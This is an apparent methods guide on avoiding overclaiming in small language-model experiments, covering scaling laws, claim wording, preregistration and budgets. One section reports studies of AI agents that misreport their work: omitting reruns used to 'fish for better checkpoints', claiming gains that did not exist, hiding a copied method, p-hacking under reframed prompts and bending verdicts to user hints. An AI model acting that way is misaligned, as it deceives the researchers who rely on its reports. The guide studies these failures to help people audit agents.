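Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws to separate samples of runs from the same small models. The laws' predictions agreed near the data but diverged farther from it. Their estimates of the irreducible error varied widely, and in a long enough extrapolation, that estimate determines which method appears better.

A simplified version of the law, a straight line on logarithmic axes, shows how errors grow. Their formula for it gives the effect of an error at size j, out of K evenly spaced sizes, on the prediction for size m:

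h = 1/K + 12(m − c)(j − c)/(K(K² − 1)), with c = (K + 1)/2

An experiment might measure loss at four model sizes from 4 to 34 million parameters, each double the last, and use the results to predict the loss at one billion, the ninth size in the series. If the measured loss is 1% too high at 34 million, the prediction will be 2.2% too high, while the same error at 4 million will make it 1.7% too low. Poor tuning raises the loss, and the smallest models are the hardest to tune. A method that is poorly tuned at the smallest size will therefore seem to improve unusually fast as models grow.

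### When benchmark scores don't follow the loss

Lourie and colleagues judge designs by loss because they assume that models trained on the same data have the same abilities if they reach the same loss. They warn that the assumption fails when the data change, so their method does not cover comparisons between datasets.

Even with fixed data, a lower loss does not guarantee a higher score on a particular test. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reexamined another team's results on 46 tests. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, scores fell as the loss improved, changed direction, jumped suddenly, were very noisy or showed no trend. The 39% figure describes one collection of models and tests, so it isn't a general rate.

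Small differences in setup also affected results. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, one team's scores rose steadily as loss improved, while another's went up and down. The teams' setups differed in details such as the number of answer choices. On a conversation test, changing the text used to measure validation loss reversed which of two training datasets appeared better. This dependence on the validation text is also a problem for Wang and colleagues' remedy, because at a very low learning rate the ranking mostly reflects how closely the training data resemble that text. However, they also checked their rankings on five benchmarks.

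### Testing and wording a claim about size

Suppose the researcher from the coding example wants to say that training on worked exercises, compared with training on the same exercises with their solutions shuffled, helps more as models grow.

Each arm needs its own learning rate at each size. The researcher could try five rates, choose the best on practice problems rather than on HumanEval, and extend the range if the best rate is at either end. The best of five scores is partly due to luck, so the final comparison should use new seeds. With two arms and three sizes, this takes 30 tuning runs, plus 18 final runs if each arm is trained with three seeds at each size. A researcher without enough compute for the search can still add "at a learning rate of 0.0001" to the claim, so that readers know another rate might change the result.

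A claim about a trend needs at least three sizes, because a line fits any two points perfectly. Lourie and colleagues prefer a few widely separated sizes to many similar ones, and in the normalization study they fitted the law to two sizes and checked it on the third. Three sizes are still weak evidence. If the true gain is the same at every size and the measurements are equally noisy, the measured gains will steadily rise or fall by chance one time in three with three sizes, and one time in 60 with five.

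Training models at more sizes is not always the best use of computing when the aim is only to choose between options. *DataDecide* (2025) compared 25 training datasets using models of 4 million to one billion parameters. For the same amount of computing, eight methods based on scaling laws predicted the best dataset no more accurately than ranking the datasets at one small size. Wang and colleagues object that *DataDecide* used the same training settings for every dataset. Still, a single size may be enough to pick a dataset, as long as the researcher doesn't also claim a trend across sizes.

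Repeating an experiment on a second model family tests whether the result depends on one developer's data and design, as it did in the mathematics experiments with random rewards. König and colleagues warn that averaging results across families can hide differences between them, so researchers should report each family's results separately.

The main claim should name the range of model sizes that the study tested. *Does Step Law Transfer to Small-Scale Language Models?* (2026) tests a formula for choosing hyperparameters. Its limitations section clearly states that it used one seed and that the main analysis covers models of 0.25 to 2.03 million parameters. But readers could take the phrase "Below 59M Parameters" in its subtitle to include sizes almost 30 times larger than any in that analysis.

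Suppose the coding study finds gains of 5, 6 and 8 points in Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and a gain of 1 point in a one-billion-parameter Llama model. If scores vary between training runs as much as in the earlier example, each gain is uncertain by about 4.5 points on these 164 problems. An overbroad summary would be:

"Training on worked exercises improves the coding ability of language models, and the benefit grows with scale."

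The results support this instead:

Three Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters scored 5 to 8 points higher on HumanEval after training on worked exercises than after training on shuffled ones.

The new sentence drops the claim about scale because the 3-point difference between the smallest and largest gains is uncertain by about 6 points (4.5 × √2). The Llama result belongs next to this sentence in the abstract: "In a one-billion-parameter Llama model, we found no clear gain (1 point, 95% interval −3.5 to +5.5)."

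## Overclaiming when AI agents run and write up the experiment

AI agents can now write the code for a small experiment, run it and draft the report. Agents ran the month-long mixture-of-experts study described earlier, and a language model did the audit in the quantization study. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Their success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 35% for launching them.

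A person who has an agent run and write up a whole experiment may see only the finished report, and can then publish a claim that nobody has checked. If they had run the experiment by hand, they would have seen some of the crashes, odd outputs and disappointing runs before writing the conclusion.

### How often agents overclaim

K-Dense, a company that sells an AI research assistant, tested how agents handle real requests from its users. *K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) drew 200 sessions at random from about 18,000 and kept only the user's first message and any attached files. Nine models each received every request, with the same tools and no chance to ask questions. Removing the 22 requests that at least one model had refused left 178 requests and 1,602 runs.

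Three language models judged every run without being told which model had produced it. Each judge received the request, the final answer and a summary of the agent's actions, and could open the files the agent had left. Judges were instructed to check, for example, whether a number in the answer appeared in the results file. They also tagged faults from a list of 16. The most common tag was overclaiming, in 31.4% of the 4,806 assessments, followed by missing output files, in 22.6%.

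The 31.4% is the rate for one judge's verdict on one run. The share of runs that overclaimed depends on how many judges have to agree:

| Judges who tagged the run | Share of runs | Share expected if judges tagged 31.4% of runs at random |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 54.4% | 67.7% |
| At least two | 26.9% | 23.4% |
| All three | 12.9% | 3.1% |

All three judges agreed roughly four times as often as expected by chance, so they were detecting something in common. But half of the tagged runs had a tag from only one judge. When one judge tagged a run, each other judge also tagged it only 56% of the time.

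The true rate could lie outside the range from 12.9% to 54.4%, because no person scored any of the runs. All three judges can miss an overclaim that takes expert knowledge to notice, or object to a sentence that an expert would accept.

The rate of overclaiming ranged from 6.4% of assessments for GPT-5.6 Sol to 68.2% for Gemini 3.6 Flash. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the judges, and it scored its own runs 0.83 points higher (out of 10) than the other judges' scores would predict. This doesn't explain its low rate, because the other two judges tagged at most 9.6% of its runs as overclaiming, on average. GPT-5.6 Sol may have raised Claude Opus 5's rate, which was 32.6%, because it scored that model's work about 1.8 points lower than the other judges did.

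All four researchers work for K-Dense, which had no role in developing the nine models. The requests came from many sciences, and each model attempted each request once, so the percentages may not apply to a small language model experiment in which a person questions the agent along the way. When judges tagged a run for misusing statistics, they also tagged it for overclaiming 92% of the time, and that pattern is likely to hold in small experiments too.

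### Reruns that the write-up left out

The research group Epoch AI looked more closely at how agents come to overstate a result. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had to invent a new way to train a language model after pretraining. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. The researchers compared the results with those of a recent human-devised method that neither model had seen.

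On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it also made training much slower. When the researchers compared scores after similar training times and counted only the legitimate part of the method, the figure fell to 15%. Fable's method gave no real improvement, though Fable claimed one in its write-up.

Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to get a lucky score. In its notes, Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). In its write-up, Fable mentioned them only in passing and only for some measures. Sol left its reruns out of its write-up. Owen and Bye leave open whether this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behavior.

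In the coding example, where scores vary by 2 points between training runs, the best of five identical runs would beat the average by about 2.3 points, and the best of twenty by about 3.7. Checking the reported score against the saved results would find nothing wrong, because the score came from a real run.

The write-ups also exaggerated how new the methods were. Both described in detail mechanisms that had little effect, and they hardly acknowledged the earlier work they drew on. A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method, which it had probably seen in training. Its write-up did not mention that method, even though the model had searched the starting code for the method's name.

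This case shows that a researcher may need the agent's logs to find hidden reruns. It covers one task with one human method for comparison, so it can't show how often agents hide them.

### When the researcher wants a particular answer

An agent may also search for a result because the researcher seems to want it. Asher and colleagues (2026) tested this in a working paper, *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?* P-hacking means trying different analysis specifications to get a significant result. They had coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI analyze data from four published political science studies that had found little or no effect. Across 640 sessions, they varied how the prompt described the research and how strongly it pushed for a significant finding.

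With ordinary prompts, the two agents' estimates stayed close to the published ones, and both agents refused direct requests to p-hack. But when the prompt presented trying many analyses as a way to report uncertainty, both did so and reported inflated estimates. The inflation was greater for observational studies, which leave more choices to the analyst, than for randomized experiments.

This is reassuring for blatant requests but less so for ordinary research, where someone might sincerely ask an agent to "see how large the effect could be". Language model experiments also leave many choices open, as in Vaccaro's anchoring study.

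Even a hint can change an agent's conclusion. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave agents the same data but different personas, and the agents often reached opposite conclusions that matched their personas' beliefs. On an immigration dataset that 42 human teams had analyzed, the agents reproduced 72% of the gap between the estimates of teams with different ideologies. A more capable model isn't necessarily harder to sway. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) reports that the models most accurate with neutral wording often shifted the most when pressured toward one answer.

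An AI agent can draw a different conclusion from the same numbers. *Agent Sycophancy and Confirmation Bias* (2026), a guide for users of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, describes an experiment in which wording that favored the hypothesis raised the share of "supported" verdicts from 10% to 90%. The statistical analysis did not change, but the agent left out the rule for turning the estimates into a verdict.

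### Checks on an agent's report

The first check is to trace every number in the text to a saved file. The researcher can ask the agent for a list that gives the file and the calculation behind each number, then open the files. Statements without numbers need the same treatment. For the coding study, part of the finished list might look like this:

| Statement in the agent's report | What the files contain | Verdict |
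|---|---|---|
| "Passes rose from 25 to 33" | 25 passes for the original model, and an average of 33 for the fine-tuned ones | Correct |
| "Averaged over five seeds" | Results for three seeds | Wrong |
| "The gain was consistent" | Changes of +15, +11 and −2 problems | Too strong |
| "We tried no other settings" | 14 runs in the launch log | Wrong |

A short program can check whether each number in a draft appears in the results, but it would not catch the problems in the last two rows.

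Rerunning the main result from a clean start also shows whether it depends on a leftover file, an unrecorded manual change or code that the agent never ran. The researcher copies the code to an empty folder on a fresh machine or account, without the agent's saved results, and runs the documented commands. A project that can't repeat the training can still rescore the saved outputs, which takes minutes.

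If the rerun includes new training, the score will not match exactly. A new training run can expose an invented 15-point gain but not a 2-point exaggeration, because a difference that small could come from variation between seeds.

The researcher should also ask for a list of failed and abandoned runs, with the reason for stopping each one. Because the agents in Epoch AI's test left reruns out of their write-ups, this list needs an independent check. The simplest way is to compare it with the computing bill. If the report describes six training runs of two hours each on one GPU and the provider charged for 40 GPU-hours, the list has to account for the other 28. A launch script that records the time, settings and seed of every run also works, as long as the agent can't start runs without it or edit the log.

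The decision rule, test items and scoring code belong somewhere the agent can read but not change, such as a public registry or a repository whose password only the researcher has. As with a solo researcher's plan, a hash kept in the same folder is not enough. Brueckner and colleagues made the agents' outputs read-only before judging and compared hashes from before and after, which confirmed that the judges had changed nothing.

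Locking the rule does not make an agent follow it. In the experiment with the "supported" verdicts, the agent left the rule out rather than weakening it. The researcher should therefore apply the rule personally or put it in a fixed script that prints the verdict, and base the main claim on that verdict.

An agent's own checks can't replace independent ones. In *K-Bench*, Claude Opus 5 checked its own work an average of 23.9 times per run, about 41 times as often as Gemma 4 31B. Judges still tagged it for overclaiming in about a third of assessments, compared with 44% for Gemma. In *A quick update on using Claude Fable 5 for research*, a user describes a preprint for which the agent used nearly half of its 8 million tokens on verification, but that figure came from the agent's own audit and needs checking as well.

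### Agents as auditors

Agents also make it much cheaper to check research. Reviewing the 1,602 runs in *K-Bench* cost about $997, or 21 cents per assessment. A small project could therefore have three models examine its report and files for less than a dollar, if its files are no larger than those in the study. AI coding tools helped with the re-analysis of the GPT-5.5 size estimate.

Agents can also run many versions of an analysis. In *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science* (2026), a researcher gave Claude Code the data from one of her papers and asked it to reproduce the results and vary the main analysis decisions. With very little guidance, it produced a range of alternative statistical models. Running many versions guards against overclaiming if the researcher reports all of them. Miao and colleagues point out that agents make explicit the analysis choices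 that are usually hard to see in human researchers' work.

How reliably agents find errors is less certain. *Agent Sycophancy and Confirmation Bias* reports that Codex correctly identified 90% of the irreproducible results in SocSci-Repro-Bench, which tests whether agents can tell which published social science results can be reproduced. When the prompt suggested that the results were right, that figure fell to 60%, while accuracy on reproducible results rose from 62.1% to 74.1%.

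Suppose 20 of 100 results are not reproducible, and every mistake on a reproducible result is a false alarm. With the neutral prompt, Codex would flag about 48 results, 18 of them correctly. With the confirming prompt, it would flag about 33, 12 of them correctly. About 37% of the flags are right in both cases, so the confirming prompt makes the agent miss more irreproducible results without making its flags more reliable. A researcher asking for an audit should therefore leave out any hint that the result is sound.

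False alarms are also common when models review methods. *Beyond Sycophancy* (Furtmann and Gerard, 2026) found that models almost never approved flawed methods, even when the user sounded confident or claimed authority. Their main fault was recommending changes to sound methods. How often they did so depended on which company made the model and whether the researchers used the consumer product or the API. Furtmann and Gerard advise having a person check the method when a model recommends a change, rather than taking the recommendation as evidence of a flaw.

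An auditor also needs more than the finished paper. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) concludes that an automated reviewer's scores can't be trusted on their own. It reports that a second kind of review, which considered the projects' files, found three types of failure in papers written by agents.

A small project can test how well an AI agent audits its work by planting errors. The researcher makes ten copies of the project folder and puts one fault in each, such as a length limit that cuts off answers, a few test items in the training data, or a wrong number in the abstract. The agent then audits each copy in a separate session, along with ten unchanged copies to measure false alarms. If it finds eight of the ten faults, the 95% Wilson interval for its detection rate is still wide, from 49% to 94%, and the estimate applies only to faults like the planted ones.

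## What the practices cost and who objects to them

Writing plans, running extra seeds and reading all take time that a small project could spend on another experiment. The evidence about how much time they take comes from interviews and surveys, which record people's opinions and don't measure the hours spent.

### Six students and a two-part plan

In *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023) wrote a short preregistration form for machine learning research and watched six PhD students use it. The form has two parts because researchers in this field usually try several models before choosing one. Before training anything, they record the research question, the outcome to predict, the input variables, the training and test data, the measure of success and the methods to compare with. After choosing a model but before opening the test data, they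 record the method, the seed and settings, whether anyone has already looked at the test data, and every change from the first part.

The first part deals with choices that can change a result even if nobody misuses the test data. In earlier work, Hofman studied how well a model can predict how many times people repost a message on social media. Accuracy was close to 100% when the task was to predict whether a message would get at least 10 reposts, but few messages get that many, so a model that always answers "no" is nearly always right. When the task was to predict the number of reposts, the model explained only about 35% of the variation.

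Each student had one 90-minute video session to predict depression in teenagers from a survey of American 12th graders. There were 12 possible outcome questions and 24 possible inputs. The researchers had to remind several students to commit to exact choices, such as how to fill in missing answers. One student had registered a plan to fill them in with the mean, later decided that the mode would be better, and kept the mean because of the plan.

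Afterward, the researchers asked what the students would do if the test score were lower than expected. Three said they would look for the cause but wouldn't report scores from repeated use of the test data. The other three described steps such as shrinking the model or changing its settings and then testing again, which would inflate the final score.

Hofman and colleagues conclude that several students might have produced biased estimates without the form. This is plausible, but the three students who said they would have reused the test data had already heard the researchers explain the form and had just used it. Jessica Hullman, who co-wrote the study, acknowledges in a 2023 blog post about it, *Exploring Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, that writing down parts of the plan may not be enough to prevent the problem.

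The study also had no comparison group without the form. The students were volunteers from one university department, and even in a random sample, three out of six would be compatible with a true share anywhere from 19% to 81%. So the study shows that trained researchers can make this mistake, but not how often they do or how often a plan prevents it.

All six students named at least one drawback. Two mentioned the time and effort, and one of them also feared that a plan would limit creativity. Two wanted to be able to update the plan later. One said that the best measure of success may become clear only after the model exists. Another said that preparing the inputs is normally a separate stage of the work and is hard to describe beforehand. Some pointed out that nobody can check whether a researcher followed the plan. One worried that the form would have prevented an earlier study of language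 models, then realized that the study had been exploratory and wouldn't have needed a plan.

### Better plans, longer projects

Sarafoglou, Kovacs and colleagues (2022), in *A survey on how preregistration affects the research workflow*, surveyed 355 researchers, mostly psychologists. 299 had published studies both with and without preregistration, and 56 had never preregistered. The first group rated how preregistration had affected their work, and the second group rated how they expected it would affect theirs. A rating of 4 meant no effect, higher ratings meant a benefit, and lower ratings meant harm.

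| Part of the work | Average rating, with experience | Average rating, without experience |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis plan | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Hypothesis | 5.6 | 5.1 |
| Experimental design | 5.3 | 4.8 |
| Collaboration in the team | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Stress | 3.7 | 3.1 |
| Length of the project | 3.1 | 3.0 |

Both groups agreed that preregistration makes projects longer and more stressful, but 88% of the experienced group would recommend it to others in their field, compared with 45% of the other group.

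The 88% figure is probably higher than it would be among everyone who has tried preregistration. Sarafoglou and colleagues recruited the experienced group through published preregistered papers, so people who tried it once and gave up are likely to be missing. The other group is even less representative, because only 56 of almost 2,000 people invited gave usable answers. The ratings also don't show how much longer the projects took. A one-day delay hardly matters in a six-month psychology study but would more than double the length of an experiment that takes an afternoon.

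A more detailed plan takes longer to write, and it isn't clear how much detail is worth the time. Bakker, Veldkamp and colleagues (2020) say in *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* that their data can't show whether the benefits of detailed plans outweigh the effort of preparing them.

Short plans can still restrict researchers considerably. A post on the blog Data Colada criticizes a study that rated 300 preregistrations for how informative they were, and whose own preregistration ran to 6,247 words. The post summarizes the lowest-rated plan written with the AsPredicted form in 49 words, giving the hypothesis, outcome, two conditions, analysis and sample size. These details are enough to rule out four common ways of searching for a significant result, such as dropping a condition or choosing among several outcomes. The blogger helped design AsPredicted and so has an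 interest in defending it, but readers can check the argument themselves. A plan for a language model experiment would need to be somewhat longer, because it also has to specify the prompt, length limit and parsing rule.

### The dispute in language research

Van Miltenburg and colleagues say that in their experience preregistration adds little work. Projects that need ethics approval require a similar description anyway, and the plan can serve as a start on the paper. They would like journals in the field to offer registered reports, so that reviewers can catch a design flaw before anyone runs the experiment. They accept that many good hypotheses come from looking at data, as Gelman and Loken said of their own research. In such cases, they suggest confirming the finding on a new test set.

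Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023) answered with a dialogue between two invented philosophers, *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*. Søgaard and colleagues assume that reviewers have to approve each plan, so some of their seven objections apply less to a short file that researchers write for themselves.

1. Researchers can find a hypothesis in the literature after seeing their results. Someone who discovers that a model transfers knowledge best between similar languages can look up an older paper that predicted this, and present the prediction as the reason for the study. But a dated plan would show that the prediction came later, so this is a better argument for preregistration than against it.

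2. The field may drift toward confirmatory work. If reviewers treat a plan as a badge of quality, supervisors may steer students away from open-ended studies. One of the philosophers would welcome that. Vaccaro gives a better answer, which is that a surprising finding becomes more credible when researchers label it exploratory and then confirm it in a registered study. This works only if reviewers also accept exploratory papers.

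3. Researchers need to be able to reclassify a study as exploratory. In the dialogue, Ann and Bob both expect the same training technique to win. Ann finds that a rival technique is better and reports this as if she had predicted it, while Bob keeps trying datasets until his favorite wins. Bob misleads readers more, and a rule against any change of plan might encourage people to do what he did. Van Miltenburg and colleagues already allow changes that researchers report, so there is little disagreement here.

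4. Publication bias may get worse. A single success shows that a method can help, but showing that it never helps would take tests in every possible setting. Researchers who have to commit in advance may therefore choose safe hypotheses that are likely to give positive results. However, this compares a narrow positive claim with a universal negative one. Showing that a method gains less than 4 points on one test takes about as many items as detecting a 4-point gain.

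5. Registration makes it easier to claim an idea without doing the work. Bob registers a study, Ann drops the same idea, and Bob never runs the experiment. Van Miltenburg and colleagues point out that researchers can keep a plan private until they finish. Two groups may then do the same study, but independent repeats are useful. In *Qualitative study reveals perceived barriers and facilitators of preregistration in animal research*, people who had never preregistered feared that others would take their ideas, while those who had done so saw the dated record as protection.

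6. A public prediction may increase the temptation to search for a positive result. People who have predicted a gain may feel that they have to defend it, and following up a null result means registering more experiments. Søgaard and colleagues give no measurements of this pressure. A decision rule that covers null results would reduce it, as would registering a question without a prediction.

7. Too much caution costs discoveries. Attempts to reduce false positives tend to reduce true ones as well, and most language experiments do little harm if they are wrong. But a plan doesn't reduce the power of the test it describes. What it does use up is time for other experiments, so the objection is strongest for quick studies that nobody will rely on.

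Søgaard and colleagues propose requiring preregistration only for confirmatory studies where a false result could do serious harm, such as those on legal or medical systems. For other work, they think people will correct mistakes quickly because the field publishes so much openly. This is doubtful, since Reiter (2024) complains in *make your next experiment a bit better* that language researchers are reluctant to correct or retract flawed papers. In the cases described earlier, Li revised the GPT-5.5 estimate, but the faulty airline scores stayed in the leaderboard's archive.

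### When an experiment costs a dollar

Vaccaro quotes a 2023 objection from the economist John Horton and colleagues that it is hard to see the benefit of preregistration when an experiment costs "$1 and 30 seconds". According to Vaccaro, they argue that preregistration suits traditional experiments because each one is expensive, which already discourages people from trying many versions.

Vaccaro replies that low cost makes preregistration more necessary. At Horton's prices, running 100 versions of an experiment costs $100 and takes 50 minutes, and at least one false positive is almost certain across that many independent tests. Vaccaro compares this with meta-analyses, which pool published studies and cost almost nothing to redo with different choices. Because of this, researchers in that field now widely support registering them.

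Low cost also makes it easier for other people to rerun an experiment, but Vaccaro argues that publishing the code isn't enough, because it reproduces the version in the paper but doesn't reveal the other 99. Reviewers rarely have time to look for those themselves.

Horton's objection does hold for individual trial runs, because half an hour is too long to spend planning a 30-second experiment. It makes more sense to write one plan, for the run that will be used to judge the claim, and to record how many trial runs came before it.

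Maziarz expects researchers in search of novel results to preregister designs that contradict each other. Even if 20 teams followed the same honest plan to test an effect that doesn't exist, one of them would get a false positive on average, and varied designs add to the disagreement. Maziarz cites an analysis of 19 social science projects in which differences in design mattered about as much as differences in data analysis. Each team would follow its plan, but together they would do what one dishonest researcher does by trying many versions. Maziarz calls this "pre-hacking".

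Maziarz explains how contradictory findings could build up but doesn't estimate how often researchers choose designs for this reason. One person can't change what journals reward, but a small project can include an earlier study's prompt and settings as one of its conditions to check whether a different result comes from the new design.

Plans also create work for readers, who have to compare them with the finished papers. Maziarz cites a study that found that about half of preregistered psychology papers left out at least one registered hypothesis.

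### Exploring before planning

Neel Nanda studies the computations inside language models and has supervised more than 20 papers. In *How I Think About My Research Process* (2025), he argues that researchers often start without knowing the right question. A researcher may begin by asking what chat training changes in a model and, after many small experiments, arrive at a testable question, such as whether the model stores a summary of the user's message at the marker that ends it. A plan written on the first day would have committed the researcher to the wrong question. Nanda thinks junior researchers often get stuck because they believe they should already have a hypothesis.

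A second post, *My Research Process: Key Mindsets* (2025), argues for speed. Nanda recommends choosing experiments by how much they teach per unit of time, and trying quick, rough ones first in case the idea is hopeless. In his view, believing something false for a while does little harm if the researcher keeps trying to disprove it. He adds that too much skepticism at this stage can be harmful, because researchers find good experiments by working out what an unproven idea would imply.

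Nanda sets higher standards once there is a hypothesis to test. Researchers should then measure more and pick any individual examples at random. Before publication, they need evidence that would convince a skeptical outsider, which takes strong baselines and a search for other explanations. Nanda estimates that at least half of papers are basically useless because their authors were not skeptical enough. This estimate and the advice on speed both come from personal experience, mostly in one branch of the field where experiments are unusually fast.

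A researcher can explore quickly and still preregister. They explore freely, pick one claim, write a short plan for testing it, and then test it on data they didn't use while exploring. *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers*, also by Nanda, recommends building a paper around one to three specific claims, so there shouldn't be many to confirm.

Small projects have difficulty finding fresh data. Using half of HumanEval for exploration and half for the final test would leave only 82 problems for each. In the earlier example of two models with a true gap of 6 points, this would reduce the chance of detecting the gap from about 40% to 23%. Exploring on other programming problems and saving all of HumanEval for the final test is better. A researcher who has already explored on HumanEval needs a different final test.

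### Claiming too little

Researchers who are afraid of overclaiming can mislead people by underclaiming. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, describes papers that made language models look less capable than they were, in some cases by citing old models' failures as if they applied to new ones. In 2017, researchers altered the passages in a reading test in a way that confused models but not people, and the best model's score fell from 81 to 39. By 2019, a newer model scored 69 on the same altered test, but later papers still cited the 2017 result as evidence about current systems.

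Researchers also kept studying old models. Bowman looked at ten randomly chosen papers analyzing pretrained models from a 2021 conference, and none included a model released after summer 2019. Using a newer model could change the results substantially. On one common-sense test, the 2018 model BERT scored slightly below chance, while a newer model with a very similar design scored 96%.

If researchers build a test only from questions that a particular model got wrong, that model will score zero on it, however capable it is, and similar models will do badly too. Even a careful person could score zero on such a test, because people disagree about the right answers to some questions.

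Bowman argues that underclaiming damages researchers' credibility. A company that sees a model working well has little reason to trust researchers who say the model understands nothing, and may then ignore their accurate warnings about bias. Understating progress also leaves people less prepared for more capable systems. These are arguments rather than measured effects, but they don't depend on the outdated models in Bowman's examples.

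Small projects are especially likely to make this mistake because they often test small models. A 0.6-billion-parameter model's failure on a set of word problems doesn't show that language models can't solve them. Bowman proposes that anyone reporting a failure should say what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick it or a similar model. For example:

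"Qwen3-0.6B, which is far weaker than the best current models, failed 70 of 100 word problems. We did not select the problems for difficulty."

Vague wording can also hide a good result. If fine-tuning raises a score by 8 points with a 95% interval from 3 to 13, writing that it "may possibly help" omits the evidence that it did help on this test. Reporting the gain and its interval is more cautious and more informative.

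### A budget for a two-week project

Suppose the researcher in the coding example has ten eight-hour working days and rents one GPU for $2 an hour. Training a model takes three hours, and testing one takes half an hour. Without the extra practices, the researcher trains one model and tests both it and the original, which takes 4 GPU-hours. These figures and those in the table are illustrative assumptions.

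| Practice | Researcher's hours | GPU-hours | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the plan | 1 | 0 | $0 |
| Reading 100 outputs | 4 | 0 | $0 |
| Training with two extra seeds | 2 | 7 | $14 |
| One control, trained on shuffled solutions | 3 | 3.5 | $7 |
| Total | 10 | 10.5 | $21 |

The hour for the plan is twice the estimate in the one-person template because it includes time for details such as the parsing rule. Reading takes two minutes per output, plus 40 minutes to record faults and search for more of the same kind. The control takes longer to set up than the extra seeds because the researcher has to prepare and check new training data.

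Together, the four practices take an eighth of the researcher's working time. They also increase computing from 4 to 14.5 GPU-hours, which adds only $21 at these prices. If each training run took three days instead of three hours, the three extra runs would cost about $435.

A researcher who can spare only five of the ten hours should keep the plan and the reading, since narrower wording can make up for the missing runs. Without extra seeds, the researcher has to specify that the result held "in one training run", and without the control, they can't attribute the gain to the correct solutions in the exercises. Reading the answers can reveal that the harness cut them off, which makes the score wrong in a way that narrower wording can't correct. The plan takes only an hour, and without it the researcher would have to call the result exploratory.

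If compute is scarcer than time, half of the extra GPU-hours would be enough for one more training run. The control is the better choice if the paper will try to explain why the training works. Otherwise, a second seed is more useful. Two runs are too few to measure the spread between seeds, but they can reveal a very large one, like that in the Greek reasoning study. In a project that only prompts an existing model, repeats may cost a few cents each, so there is little reason to drop any.
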